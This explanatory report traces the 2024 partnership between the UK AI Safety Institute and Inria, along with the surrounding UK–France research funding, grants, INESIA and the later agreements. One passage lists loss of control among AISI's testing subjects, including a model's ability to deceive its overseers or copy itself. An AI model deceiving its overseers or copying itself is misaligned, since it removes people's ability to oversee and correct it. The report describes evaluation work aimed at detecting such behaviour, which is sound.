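# The UK–France AI safety research partnership of 2024 between the AI Safety Institute and Inria

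## Background: two institutes, a research programme and a summit to prepare

On 29 February 2024 Michelle Donelan and Sylvie Retailleau, the British and French science ministers, met in London, endorsed a joint declaration on research and announced £800,000 for joint funding bids. They also announced a partnership on AI safety between the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) and Inria, France's national institute for research in digital science and technology. The partnership linked two very different kinds of organisation. The public record supports a fairly firm judgement on the grants but a much weaker one on the AI partnership.

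The UK government's press release that day, *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association* (2024), presented all of this as one package, but the parts had separate origins. The AI partnership was part of the diplomacy that began with the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The money for joint bids followed from the UK's return to the European Union's research programme. The committee that met that day dated back to a Franco-British summit in March 2023, before AISI existed.

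### The Bletchley Park summit and the AI Safety Institute

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, it was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the new institute on 26 October 2023. A week later, in a letter to a House of Lords committee titled *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) explained that the taskforce was moving into a more permanent structure and attached a paper on its functions.

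Under the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the taskforce's research team became the core of AISI, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed in post. Policy staff in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over two of the taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. AISI is also part of DSIT (Buckley, *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, techUK, 2024). The taskforce began with £100 million, and ministers promised to maintain its 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided AISI could show it still needed that much.

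The government gave AISI three tasks: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and exchanging information. An evaluation here means a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The early ones would cover four subjects:

- misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons
- effects on society, such as manipulation and biased outputs
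- the strength of a system's safeguards and security
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its overseers or to copy itself

The government wanted research to produce better evaluation methods, tools for regulators and approaches to safer systems that companies had neglected. Information exchange meant voluntary channels between governments, companies, academics and the public, including sharing test results with other countries where AISI could do so safely. A foreign partner could in principle help with any of this, but evaluations are the hardest part to share because they depend on access to companies' models and, for some national security questions, on very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

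AISI is not a regulator, and it does not decide whether a model can be released or declare any model safe. It relied on companies to give it access to unreleased models voluntarily, which is why the Bletchley Park summit mattered. The UK hosted the summit, the first international one on AI safety, on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the institute's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI. The countries at the summit also agreed on an international report on the science of AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with AISI as secretariat.

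The summit was meant to be the first of a series. The UK government confirmed on the closing day, in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, that South Korea would host the next one. France was to follow. On 5 February 2024 Hogarth wrote only that a third summit "is expected in France". By the end of that month the UK government was saying that France would host it "later this year", though the Paris meeting took place in February 2025. France therefore had an AI summit to prepare when the two ministers met in London, soon after Britain had hosted its own.

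AISI was still small, with 23 technical researchers and plans for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. Hogarth had just recruited two research directors, Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, to work beside a third, Yarin Gal. More than 20 outside organisations were helping with the tests or related work, twice as many as at the time of the previous progress report. The institute had only recently begun testing models before their release. Given its size and a summit in Seoul a few months off, it had few people to spare for a new research partnership and good reason to look for researchers elsewhere.

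AISI quickly took on its testing role. It had evaluated 16 models by November 2024, according to *Our First Year*, a review by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung. Its methods included automated question sets, red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour, and trials that measured whether AI help made novices better at a potentially harmful task. AISI had also signed an agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024, and by November the two governments had run several joint testing exercises. These exercises give a rough yardstick for the French partnership because they show what two testing institutes could achieve and report publicly within about seven months.

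### Inria and the French side

France had no such institute in February 2024. A month earlier, the CSNP (2024), a commission of French parliamentarians and outside experts on digital and postal policy, had recommended that the state create an independent national authority for AI. The government did not announce INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation and security, until 31 January 2025, so France had to put forward an existing body for the partnership. The ministers did not explain in their announcement why they picked Inria, but its place in French AI policy makes the choice easy to understand.

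The French state founded Inria in 1967 under the Plan Calcul, a programme meant to make the country less dependent on others in computing. It is a public research establishment that answers to the ministers for research and industry. According to the *Rapport d'évaluation d'Inria* (2024) by Hcéres, the French authority that evaluates research bodies, 4,742 people contributed to Inria's work at the end of 2022, of whom Inria employed 2,805 and its partners 1,937. Inria spent €260 million that year and had nine research centres, from Lille to Sophia-Antipolis.

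These figures are far larger than AISI's 23 researchers, but the comparison is slightly misleading because Inria covers all of computer science and applied mathematics, and only part of its staff studies AI. Inria's researchers also work in project teams with renewable four-year terms, and most teams are run jointly with universities, engineering schools or companies. This structure works well for producing papers, software and doctoral students, but it is not set up for testing a company's unreleased model in the weeks before launch.

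Unlike other French laboratories, Inria had a mandate from the state to coordinate national research on digital technology and AI. In January 2024, a month after a speech on research by President Emmanuel Macron, it also took charge of a national "programme agency" for digital technology, which helps to plan and steer research across French institutions. Inria's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) lists the evaluation of AI among the agency's six thematic programmes, alongside cybersecurity and quantum technology. The AI evaluation programme was the part of Inria's work closest to AISI's main activity. French policymakers also often turned to Inria. For example, the same CSNP opinion that called for a new AI authority proposed putting Inria in charge of building new datasets.

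None of this gave Inria any power over AI companies. Its legal missions cover research, technology transfer, international exchange, expert advice to government and work on technical standards. The decree that defines them was last amended in 2014, and the Hcéres committee urged the state to update it. The partnership therefore linked a government unit that tested models with companies' consent and a research institute that had no formal testing role, so research was the obvious area for them to work on together.

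Inria also had a link to London through the Inria London Programme, which it set up with University College London (UCL) in 2019. The programme's scientific director, the machine-learning researcher Benjamin Guedj, holds posts at both institutions; a biography of Guedj dates his role as founder and director from 2020. The programme was still active in May 2026, when Guedj co-organised an afternoon meeting at UCL for French digital scientists in Britain, as the invitation in Inria Alumni's *Get-Together at UCL in London* (2026) shows. Two other institutions had formed a link earlier, in July 2018, when the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, signed a memorandum of understanding with the French institute DATAIA. British diplomats in Paris had helped to arrange the agreement, according to the UK government's *SIN France plays a key role in the agreement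 of a UK-France* memorandum. Such a memorandum records what two parties intend to do and is not normally legally binding.

These older ties make it harder to trace what the 2024 partnership achieved. A French researcher at UCL who writes a paper on AI safety with British colleagues may have had no help from AISI. The UK government's *UK Science and Innovation Network summary* (2024), a July overview of research links with France, lists the agreement between Inria and AISI separately from the Inria London programme on AI, and evidence for one should not be counted as evidence for the other.

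### Horizon Europe and the joint committee

The money announced in February 2024 mainly concerned Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme for 2021–2027, and had little to do with AI safety. The British government puts the programme's value at around £80 billion. It has three "pillars": basic science, global challenges and industrial competitiveness (which has the largest budget), and innovation. Much of the funding goes to consortia of universities, institutes and companies from several countries that bid together for a grant.

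When the UK left the EU, it lost its automatic place in the EU's research programme. Non-EU countries can take part by paying for association. The post-Brexit trade agreement provided for British association, but the European Commission withheld approval during a wider dispute over trading arrangements in Northern Ireland. This created uncertainty for projects unrelated to the dispute. *Anglo-French research venture bridge of knowledge and learning to Europe*, an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, Felix, described a new research centre of Imperial and the French research organisation CNRS whose funding depended on ratification of the UK's membership. During those years, Britain instead signed research agreements with individual countries, including one with India that Chemistry World reported as the latest in a series.

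The two sides reached an agreement in September 2023, and association began on 1 January 2024. It covers the whole programme except the European Innovation Council's "accelerator", a scheme for young companies. The agreement also included an automatic rebate, which returns money to the UK if its researchers win far less than the country pays in. Members of the European Parliament have since expressed concern about the rebate.

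British teams needed more than the legal right to take part to return to consortia. Assembling a bid takes months and depends on personal contacts, and for three years European coordinators had good reason to choose partners whose funding was certain. The British government evidently saw the problem this way. Its press release of 12 February 2024, *UK and EU science chiefs urge British researchers and businesses work together*, announced advertising in Italy and Spain to persuade firms and researchers there to work with British ones. With the British Academy, it was already offering "pump-priming" grants of up to £10,000, aimed at people who had never applied to Horizon, to pay for preparing a larger bid rather than for the research itself. The Franco-British fund announced later that month applied the same idea to a single country. Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, started another campaign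 after the change of government, according to the UK government's *UK redoubles Horizon push as Kyle forges deeper R&I links with EU*.

Evroux (2026) counted 5,970 UK participations in Horizon projects as of 9 January 2026, more than for any other associated country, in *Research and innovation*, a briefing for the European Parliament. Association opened the programme to UK applicants generally, and a bilateral fund of £800,000 can account for very few of these participations. Any claim about the fund's effect therefore has to rest on the particular bids it paid for.

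The joint committee predates both association and AISI. Sunak and Macron agreed to create it at the 36th Franco-British summit, in Paris on 10 March 2023, where most of their agreements concerned Ukraine, defence, energy and migration. The UK government's *UK-France Joint Leaders' Declaration* (2023) mentions the committee in one sentence near the end, in a section on social and economic ties that also covers museums, school trips and the Bayeux Tapestry. The leaders described it as a "high-level scientific dialogue" on fields such as AI, quantum physics, space, health and climate change. They attached no budget to it, whereas in the same text the UK promised France €541 million over three years for policing the Channel. The passage on the committee named AI as one example of an emerging technology and did not mention AI safety.

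Sunak and Macron wanted the committee to meet for the first time in 2023, but it first met on 29 February 2024, two months after Britain's association with Horizon took effect. Its priorities were AI, hydrogen, space and research security. The delay helped, because a fund for joint Horizon bids would have made little sense while Britain's place in the programme was still in doubt.

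## The joint declaration and the money for joint research

### The meeting of 29 February 2024

Retailleau spent 28 and 29 February in London and co-chaired the committee's first meeting with Donelan, according to DG Trésor, the treasury department of the French economy ministry. The ministers were meeting in person for the first time since Britain's association with Horizon Europe took effect. Johns reports in *French research minister commends growing UK-France science collaborations* that Retailleau also took a delegation of French research leaders to Imperial College London. Imperial was already working with French partners on 61 Horizon Europe projects before the new fund existed.

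Officials had done some preparation for the February meeting, most visibly on hydrogen. Six researchers from Britain's two national hydrogen research hubs travelled to France on 30 January 2024 for three days of laboratory visits and a trade show, ending with a workshop at the British Embassy in Paris. The French research ministry and CNRS sent people to the workshop. The UK government's *UK-France best practice exchange on research security*, which is about hydrogen despite its title, credits the trip with a strong hydrogen strand at the February meeting. The biggest known success of the grants later came from hydrogen research.

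### What the ministries declared

Three ministries stand behind the text that the ministers endorsed: DSIT on the British side, and the research ministry (MESR) and foreign ministry (MEAE) on the French side. In DSIT, MESR and MEAE's *Joint Declaration for cooperation over Science, Innovation and Technology*, they confirm their "intention" to encourage cooperation between their research communities through the joint committee. They call themselves participants, and they write that the cooperation "may include, but is not limited to" five kinds of activity:

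- research projects and programmes that the two countries run together or coordinate
- events such as workshops and conferences
- sharing information and documents
- stays abroad for researchers, and visits by delegations
- meetings to plan strategy

This list covers almost any contact between two research systems, and the ministries did not commit to any particular item on it. They did specify that the committee would meet every two years, alternating between the UK and France, with both embassies helping to organise it. Outside experts and national bodies could attend by invitation.

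The three ministries wrote one sentence about money: "Funding will be dedicated on both sides to support selected priorities." They gave no amount, recipient or deadline. The next sentence links the activities to applications for Horizon Europe and its successors "as often as possible". The declaration is a statement of intent and has no clauses on duration, disputes or withdrawal, which a binding agreement would usually have.

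The declaration does not mention AI, AISI or Inria. Of the committee's four priorities (AI, hydrogen, space and research security), only research security appears, and only as a general principle. The ministries also committed to respecting the autonomy of research institutions, which left a body such as Inria free to make its own arrangements.

The partnership between the institutes was announced at the same event as the ministers' joint declaration, but separately, and the declaration contains nothing on AI safety. The UK government's press release of the same day suggests otherwise, because it treats AI safety as one subject of a single agreement that also covers hydrogen, space and the security of research.

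### The £800,000

The declaration did not mention the £800,000 either. The UK government described it as new funding towards research efforts in which both countries already took part, "such as Horizon Europe", intended to produce more joint bids for grants. It was seed money for applications across all the committee's priorities, of which AI was only one.

Some coverage conflated the research funding with the AI safety partnership. ForkLog, a news site, reported that the two countries had announced funding and partnerships aimed at global AI safety, with £800,000 for joint research. It also called Inria a company. The press release mentions the funding and the partnership side by side in its opening sentence, which makes them easy to confuse. DG Trésor listed the £800,000 and the AISI–Inria partnership as separate items in its note.

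Neither government published how they split the £800,000. The press release calls it "joint funding", and Universities UK, which represents British universities, later wrote that each government had committed its own money. The budgets of the first two British grant schemes, £100,000 and £300,000, add up to exactly half the total, so an equal split is a reasonable guess.

The French figures do not show whether the split was equal. In its first round, France made 13 awards of up to €50,000 each, for a maximum of €650,000, or about £550,000 at 85 pence to the euro. The total would have stayed within £400,000 only if the average award was no more than about €36,000. The French Embassy then ran a second round in 2025, so either most awards were well below the cap or France spent more than £400,000.

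### The British grants

DSIT paid for the British grants, and Universities UK International (UUKi) ran the competitions. Only British universities could apply, but their French partners could be universities, research organisations or companies. The French government paid for a separate scheme for French teams. The four competitions with a known number of awards compare as follows.

| Competition | Source of money | Limit | Awards |
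|---|---|---|---|
| First pump-priming call, closed November 2024 | DSIT, International Science Partnerships Fund | £10,000 each, £100,000 in total | 12 |
| Researcher mobility scheme, closed January 2025 | DSIT, International Science Partnerships Fund | £300,000 in total | 11 |
| Second pump-priming call, closed October 2025 | DSIT, Tactical Fund | £10,000 each | 20 |
| First Sophie Germain call, launched June 2024 | French government | €50,000 each | 13 |

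UUKi opened the first call on 31 October 2024, eight months after the ministers' announcement. Under the guidelines, Universities UK's *UUKi UK* (2024), applications closed on 29 November and winners heard on 13 December. Projects had to start in early January and finish, with all money spent, by 16 March 2025. Because this left about ten weeks for the work, UUKi excluded studies that needed laboratory supplies or ethical approval for research on people.

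The grants mostly funded the work of building a consortium. They could pay for travel, meetings, temporary assistants, checks on partners and help with writing proposals, but not for computers, overheads or the salaries of permanent staff. Lead applicants needed a doctorate, a permanent post and a French partnership that was new, recent or dormant. UUKi particularly encouraged researchers who had never won EU funding. A selection committee scored each application out of 15, with five points each for the fit of the partnership, the team's ability to deliver in time, and alignment with Horizon Europe's priorities.

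This scoring did not favour the committee's four themes. UUKi told applicants the call was open to all disciplines, and the winners included the Royal College of Music, working with a historical research laboratory in the Rhône-Alpes region. Universities UK's *UUKi announces UK-France pump-priming scheme awardees* (2025) lists all 12 winners, two more than UUKi had expected to fund. Twelve full grants would have cost £120,000, so either some winners asked for less than the maximum or DSIT added to the original £100,000.

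The mobility scheme was larger and slower. It paid for British researchers, doctoral students and research support staff to spend one to eight months with a partner in France, but not for French researchers to come to Britain. Each project could send up to three people, with at least one staying for three months or more. For this scheme, UUKi did give priority to the four themes: energy transition and hydrogen, space and Earth observation, AI "including ethics", and research security. If the 11 winners used the whole £300,000, they received an average of about £27,000 each.

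UUKi told applicants in 2024 that it had no plan for a second pump-priming call, but it opened one in 2025, citing the success of the first. The money came from DSIT's Tactical Fund, which the department uses to respond quickly to political commitments and new opportunities in science. Quantum technology replaced research security among the priority themes, and applicants now had to identify the part of Horizon Europe they would apply to. Universities UK lists 20 awards of up to £10,000 each, for a total of up to £200,000. This money was probably in addition to the original £800,000, because it came from another fund and UUKi had not planned the call. The three British competitions therefore cost up to about £600,000 in total, excluding administration.

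### The Sophie Germain scheme

The French Embassy in London runs the French scheme and named it after the mathematician Sophie Germain. It reverses the British arrangement, so a French team applies with a British partner and all the money goes to the French side. The cap of €50,000 is more than four times the British pump-priming limit and enough to pay for some actual research. The embassy still expected projects to lead to a Horizon Europe application, according to Research Connect's *Sophie Germain Funding Scheme*.

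The first Sophie Germain call opened in June 2024, about four months before its British counterpart. It drew 29 applications and funded 13 (45%), according to *The second call for project for the Sophie Germain programme* (2025), a notice from PRAIRIE, a Paris AI research institute. The second call, with a July 2025 deadline, kept the original four themes, including AI and its ethics. The two governments kept the schemes separate and did not choose winners jointly. UUKi only asked British applicants to say whether their French partner already had a Sophie Germain grant, so a pair of teams could receive funding from both countries.

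The notices for the French calls do not list the winners. This omission matters more for the AI question than for the hydrogen one, because an Inria team could most easily have applied for money itself under the Sophie Germain scheme.

### What the grants produced

By 28 May 2026 the three British competitions had supported 43 partnerships and led to 10 applications to Horizon Europe, according to Universities UK's *UK-France research collaborations advance renewable energy and AI, securing major new funding* (2026). The average acceptance rate was 31%, which suggests the competitions received about 140 applications in total, if UUKi calculated the rate from all three calls combined.

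The money was meant to produce Horizon applications, and the 43 partnerships had produced ten, fewer than one for every four. But 20 of the projects had ended only in March 2026, and Horizon calls open on a separate timetable. UUKi reported that many more bids were planned. It also required winners of the second call to report later on how their applications fared, so a better count should eventually be available.

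It is harder to know how many of the 10 applications would have happened anyway. One French partner told UUKi that their project built on a Horizon proposal the two teams had submitted together in 2024, so the grant kept an existing working relationship going. Another recipient described the scheme as a rare chance to meet international partners and understand French research culture, which is closer to what the ministers had in mind. UUKi collected these comments from people it had funded and has not published a comparison with the applicants it turned down.

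The clearest result came from Coventry University and the French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), a large public research body. They won one of the 12 grants in the first call, worth no more than £10,000. Universities UK's *UK-France research collaboration strengthened through science and innovation schemes* (2025) reports that they used it to hold technical workshops, assemble a consortium and write a Horizon Europe proposal on hydrogen systems. By May 2026 the consortium had won €2 million (about £1.7 million) from the Clean Hydrogen Joint Undertaking, which funds hydrogen research under Horizon Europe.

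The €2 million award is at least 170 times the original grant and more than the British government spent on all 43 partnerships. This somewhat overstates the scheme's return, because the money goes to a whole consortium and comes from a programme that the UK pays into. UUKi has not published Coventry's share. Coventry's lead researcher wrote that this level of work with CEA "would not have been possible" without the scheme, but also described the grant as strengthening an existing collaboration. Still, every step is documented, from the ministers' announcement through the small grant and the workshops to the large award. A £10,000 grant can plausibly determine whether researchers bid at all, and this one was in a field that officials had prepared before the ministers met.

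### AI projects, AI safety and Inria

AI was a priority theme in most of the competitions, and at least two British winners worked on it. University College London and Sorbonne University used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, to improve antibiotic production. The University of Strathclyde and Université Paris-Saclay studied "human-in-the-loop" processes, in which people interpret an AI system's results, give feedback and influence how it behaves. One French partner described a project on transport, AI and public policy but did not name the British university.

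The Strathclyde project is the closest to AI safety, since human control over AI systems is one of the field's concerns. UUKi's short description does not mention frontier models, dangerous capabilities or tests of safeguards, which AISI studied at the time. The antibiotics project applies AI to another science.

There could be others. UUKi has published descriptions of only eight of the 43 partnerships. For the other 35, the public lists name only the two institutions. None of the eight is a project on the safety of advanced AI, but the sample is too small and too clearly chosen for publicity to show what the others did.

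The lists name every French partner, and Inria is not among them. CEA appears three times across the pump-priming calls and Paris-Saclay five times across all three competitions, so the scheme did not overlook big French institutions. However, a researcher in one of Inria's many joint teams could have taken part under the name of Sorbonne University, the University of Lille or another listed partner.

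AISI could not have won any of the British money itself, because UUKi restricted applications to universities and AISI is part of the department that paid for the grants. A university could have applied for work connected with the AI partnership, but AISI and Inria would have needed another source of funds for anything they did directly. The French rules were looser. Under the Sophie Germain notices, the British partner did not have to be a university, so an Inria team could have proposed a project with AISI. Without the winners' names, it is impossible to tell whether one did.

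### The second committee meeting, May 2026

The committee held its second meeting in Paris on 28 May 2026, in keeping with the declaration's two-year schedule. By then both countries had new science ministers, Liz Kendall in Britain and Philippe Baptiste in France, and Britain had a different governing party.

The main agreement was a memorandum creating an alliance in health and AI. The University of Oxford, Université Paris Cité, the Institut Pasteur and two research facilities, Diamond Light Source in Britain and SOLEIL in France, signed it at the British Embassy on 27 May. Université Paris Cité (2026) presented the alliance as a continuation of the ministries' joint declaration. It runs from 2026 to 2031 and has three programmes, on women's health, pandemic preparedness and dangerous pathogens. None of them is on the safety of AI systems themselves. The researchers plan to use AI to analyse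 images and medical data, for example to detect drug-resistant infections sooner.

New money went to other projects. Ministers committed £894,000 to a supercomputing partnership and £300,000 to help early-career researchers live and work in both countries, in the UK government's *Millions to benefit from Sci Tech deal between UK and France*, published on 29 May. France matched the £300,000 with €330,000. This time the two governments published what each would pay, at least for researcher mobility. Imperial and CNRS also announced a joint laboratory on metabolism and signed its founding agreement in London on 10 November 2026, according to CNRS Biologie's *Le CNRS et Imperial College London inaugurent leur laboratoire commun* (2026).

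The supercomputing partnership is the one part of this package with a stated connection to AI safety. It links the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which runs the Isambard-AI machine, with GENCI, the French national body for high-performance computing. The two had announced it at a Franco-British summit on 10 July 2025. The University of Bristol's *UK-France Summit* lists "AI security and safety" as a field for joint research, along with materials science, medicine, cybersecurity, energy and engineering. The plans included student exchanges, hackathons, shared training and work on AI methods that use less computing power. Access to a large supercomputer would help safety researchers, who need one to train and test models at any significant scale. But neither AISI nor Inria was a partner in the announcement. When the British government added its £894,000 ten months later, the examples it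 gave of research on Isambard-AI were heart drugs and climate modelling.

The French Embassy changed its scheme to match the new priorities. Aix-Marseille Université's *AAP Ambassade de France au Royaume-Uni* (2026) advertises a third Sophie Germain call, which opened in June 2026. It kept only two themes, AI and health, and dropped energy, space and research security. The cap was still €50,000, and teams from any discipline could apply, including previous winners and unsuccessful applicants. A project on AI safety would fit the AI theme, though the call does not single the subject out.

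Kendall was also in Paris that week for separate talks between G7 technology ministers on 29 May. Their agenda covered the adoption and security of AI and children's safety online.

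## The link between AISI and Inria, and what became of it

### What the two sides published

The published terms of the AI partnership are only a few sentences long. In its press release of 29 February 2024, the UK government called it a "landmark" partnership in which AISI and Inria would "jointly support the safe and responsible development of AI technology". It added that France was joining a growing network of countries working together on safety testing, and that Britain had already agreed similar partnerships with the American AI Safety Institute and the government of Singapore.

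AISI published even less. Its *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes' collaboration* is a single sentence, which names the two institutes and states that they "are partnering to advance AI safety research".

The two descriptions do not quite match, because the government emphasised testing and AISI wrote only of research. AISI's version fits Inria better, since Inria had no formal testing role at the time. Two research institutes can write papers together with little preparation, but joint tests of unreleased models require access from companies, secure facilities and rules on who may see the results. Neither side published anything on these arrangements.

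The ministers' statements add little. Donelan mentioned joint work on AI safety in passing, in a comment mostly about ties between British and French researchers. Retailleau listed AI among the joint committee's priorities but did not mention safety, AISI or Inria.

Neither institute appears to have published a signed text, a budget, a work plan or the names of the people in charge. Inria does not seem to have issued its own announcement, even in French. An unpublished agreement may exist, and a British government overview of research links with France still listed the partnership in July 2024. Without known targets or deadlines, nobody outside the two institutes can check whether they did what they agreed.

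### The American and Canadian agreements

Britain made two other agreements on AI safety that spring, both more specific. On 1 April 2024 Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding that took effect immediately. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two countries' AI safety institutes intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges, and share information about the capabilities and risks of AI systems.

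UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* is one sentence long, as short as the institute's notice about Inria, but it lists four activities: joint testing, shared research, shared access to models and staff transfers.

The British press release of 29 February described the American partnership as already agreed, a month before the two countries signed the memorandum. The British government was therefore willing to call something a partnership before there was a signed text. If the French partnership ever had a signed text, neither side seems to have published it.

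The Canadian agreement followed in May 2024, just before the AI summit in Seoul. The *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence safety*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), sets out plans for secondments, joint research and shared computing. AISI would share its priority access to the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing facilities for AI, when the two institutes worked together. The governments also planned to negotiate a memorandum.

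| | AISI–Inria, February 2024 | UK–US, April 2024 | UK–Canada, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published form | Press release and one-sentence notice | Announcement of a signed memorandum | Joint ministerial statement |
| Testing | France joins a network working on tests | At least one joint exercise | Shared expertise to support testing |
| Information | No details | Risks and capabilities of models, technical research | Expertise, work on standards |
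| Staff | No details | Exchanges to be explored | Exchanges and secondments |
| Computing | No details | No details | Shared computing, including AISI's priority access |
| Next step | None announced | Immediate effect | Work towards a memorandum |

The French terms may have been thin because of the kind of partner Britain had. Inria is a research establishment with its own management and no authority to share sensitive test results on behalf of the French state, whereas Canada's minister could make commitments for a future government institute. France's lack of an AI safety institute is a weaker explanation, because Canada was still setting up its own and its government promised further details "over the coming months".

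### What can be traced to the partnership

UK AISI's next progress report, *Fourth progress report* (2024), appeared less than three months after the French announcement. In it, Hogarth listed what the institute had done since February, including its American and Canadian partnerships, and credited Donelan with driving both. He did not mention Inria, and mentioned France only as the host of the next summit. The omission suggests AISI's leaders did not regard the Inria link as one of the institute's main achievements that spring. However, Hogarth also left out Singapore, which the government had presented as a partner in testing.

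The review of AISI's first year, published in November 2024, is less informative. Ilott and Leung described joint tests with the US government and shared work on classifying risks, but they mentioned neither the French partnership nor the Canadian one. They evidently picked the strongest example of international cooperation rather than listing every agreement.

Neither institute is known to have publicly attributed any joint paper, workshop, secondment or model test to the partnership. There may well have been informal contacts, such as seminars or visits, which researchers rarely announce.

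Several other activities involving both countries could be mistaken for results of the partnership. The Franco-British Council, which promotes ties between the two countries, worked with Inria on two conferences, one at UCL in July 2024 on information warfare and one in Paris on 5 February 2025 on AI. The Council's summary of the two events does not list AISI among the partners.

French and British bodies have also done technical work together through the International Network, the group of government AI institutes launched in 2024. InDiplomacy (2025), drawing on the French foreign ministry, reports that France supplied cybersecurity datasets for a joint test led by Singapore, Japan and the UK. According to UK AISI, both countries took part in the network's third exercise, on AI agents. These tests are much closer to the work promised in the British press release than anything known to have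 come from Inria and AISI directly. But Japan, Kenya, South Korea and others also took part in the third exercise, and membership of the network is enough to explain France's participation.

### From Inria to INESIA

While the link with AISI left few traces, Inria was acquiring a role in AI evaluation at home. On 23 May 2024, in the same week as the Seoul summit, it signed a framework agreement with LNE, France's national laboratory for measurement and testing. The two planned an AI evaluation programme built around a new centre for research, experiments and checks on AI systems. LNE's *AI* (2024) gives three objectives:

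- research on security risks and on methods for evaluating general-purpose AI models
- new tests and test facilities for companies and public bodies, with priority for systems covered by the EU's AI Act
- a regular international evaluation campaign to certify how well general-purpose models perform on set tasks

LNE brought practical experience that Inria lacked. By early 2025 it had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in fields such as language processing, image processing and robotics. Most of this work differed from AISI's tests for dangerous capabilities, but LNE already knew how to run repeatable tests for outside clients.

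The agreement with LNE also met a domestic demand. The think tank Institut Montaigne had warned that France was behind Britain, the United States and Singapore, which had all announced safety institutes in late 2023. Its *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* called for an AI evaluation centre in 2024 as a first step towards a national authority. LNE said in its notice that the programme would support France's "international initiatives" on AI, but did not mention AISI. The AI Act and the pressure to catch up are enough to explain the agreement without any British influence.

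On 31 January 2025 Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, announced INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. Its four members are Inria, LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. The government brought them together without creating a new legal structure (Campus France, *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*, 2025).

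The prime minister's General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) steer INESIA. According to LNE (2025), its three missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, make advanced models secure, and support regulation. France 2030, a state investment plan, funds it. LNE gives no budget, staff numbers or schedule, and no detailed work programme from the time of the launch seems to be public.

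INESIA has no legal structure of its own, so it presumably depends on its members for staff and on the state or those members to sign agreements. This makes it more of a coordinating body than a laboratory, and a British researcher who wanted to run a test with it would probably still work with people from Inria, LNE or ANSSI. The lack of a legal structure does not rule out a partnership with AISI, which is itself part of a government department.

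INESIA was nevertheless a more natural counterpart for AISI than Inria alone. AISI and INESIA were both officially responsible for evaluating advanced models. Cyberattacks were among AISI's main concerns, and INESIA included the French cybersecurity agency. Some of AISI's work also depends on sensitive national security information, which a defence secretariat is better placed to handle than a computer science institute. Two weeks after the French announcement, AISI replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", which made the two bodies' names more alike. The French government also intended INESIA to represent it fully in the International Network. Inria was no longer the only French partner, but its researchers were part of the new body.

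### The partnership of July 2025

President Macron's state visit to Britain, from 8 to 10 July 2025, ended with the 37th Franco-British summit in Downing Street. In its account of the summit's digital agreements, the London office of DG Trésor (2025) reported that the two governments had made several partnerships official, including one between "our AI security institutes (INESIA and AISI)". The office gave no further details of what that partnership involved.

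The UK government's *UK-France Leaders Declaration* does not mention either institute. It promises that the two countries will lead Europe in "safely harnessing AI" and mentions cooperation between supercomputers, business incubators and universities. DG Trésor's one line is therefore the main public evidence for the AISI–INESIA partnership, and neither government appears to have published a text for it.

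AISI and INESIA do not seem to have announced a project or budget for their partnership. The partners in the supercomputing agreement announced at the same summit named research topics, and the British government later provided money. As with the Inria link, some of the work between AISI and INESIA could be confidential, especially if it concerns cybersecurity.

Inria and UCL agreed in London that month to create a joint research centre, which DG Trésor says was meant to give structure to their existing work on AI. That work goes back to at least 2019, when they set up the Inria London Programme. The centre may do research on AI safety, but it grew out of a relationship older than AISI, and DG Trésor does not connect it with the 2024 partnership.

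DG Trésor's bulletin also covers the Alignment Project, an AISI research programme on making AI systems behave predictably and as their designers intend. AISI's partners included its Canadian counterpart, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several British and private funders. The bulletin lists no French partner, although AISI launched the project within weeks of the summit and alignment is the kind of basic research Inria could have joined.

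### The agreements of 2026

AISI became a more attractive partner in April 2026, when it tested Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The British government had by then put £360 million into AISI, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year.

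Later that month Kendall, the British technology secretary, said that the UK would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to a Reuters story carried by ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The UK planned to publish best practice on evaluating models at a meeting of AI security institutes in July. Kendall insisted that none of this would weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

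Agreements with other countries soon followed. Australia signed a memorandum with Britain while it was still setting up its own institute. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists the memorandum's aims, which include sharing information on new capabilities and how to test AI systems.

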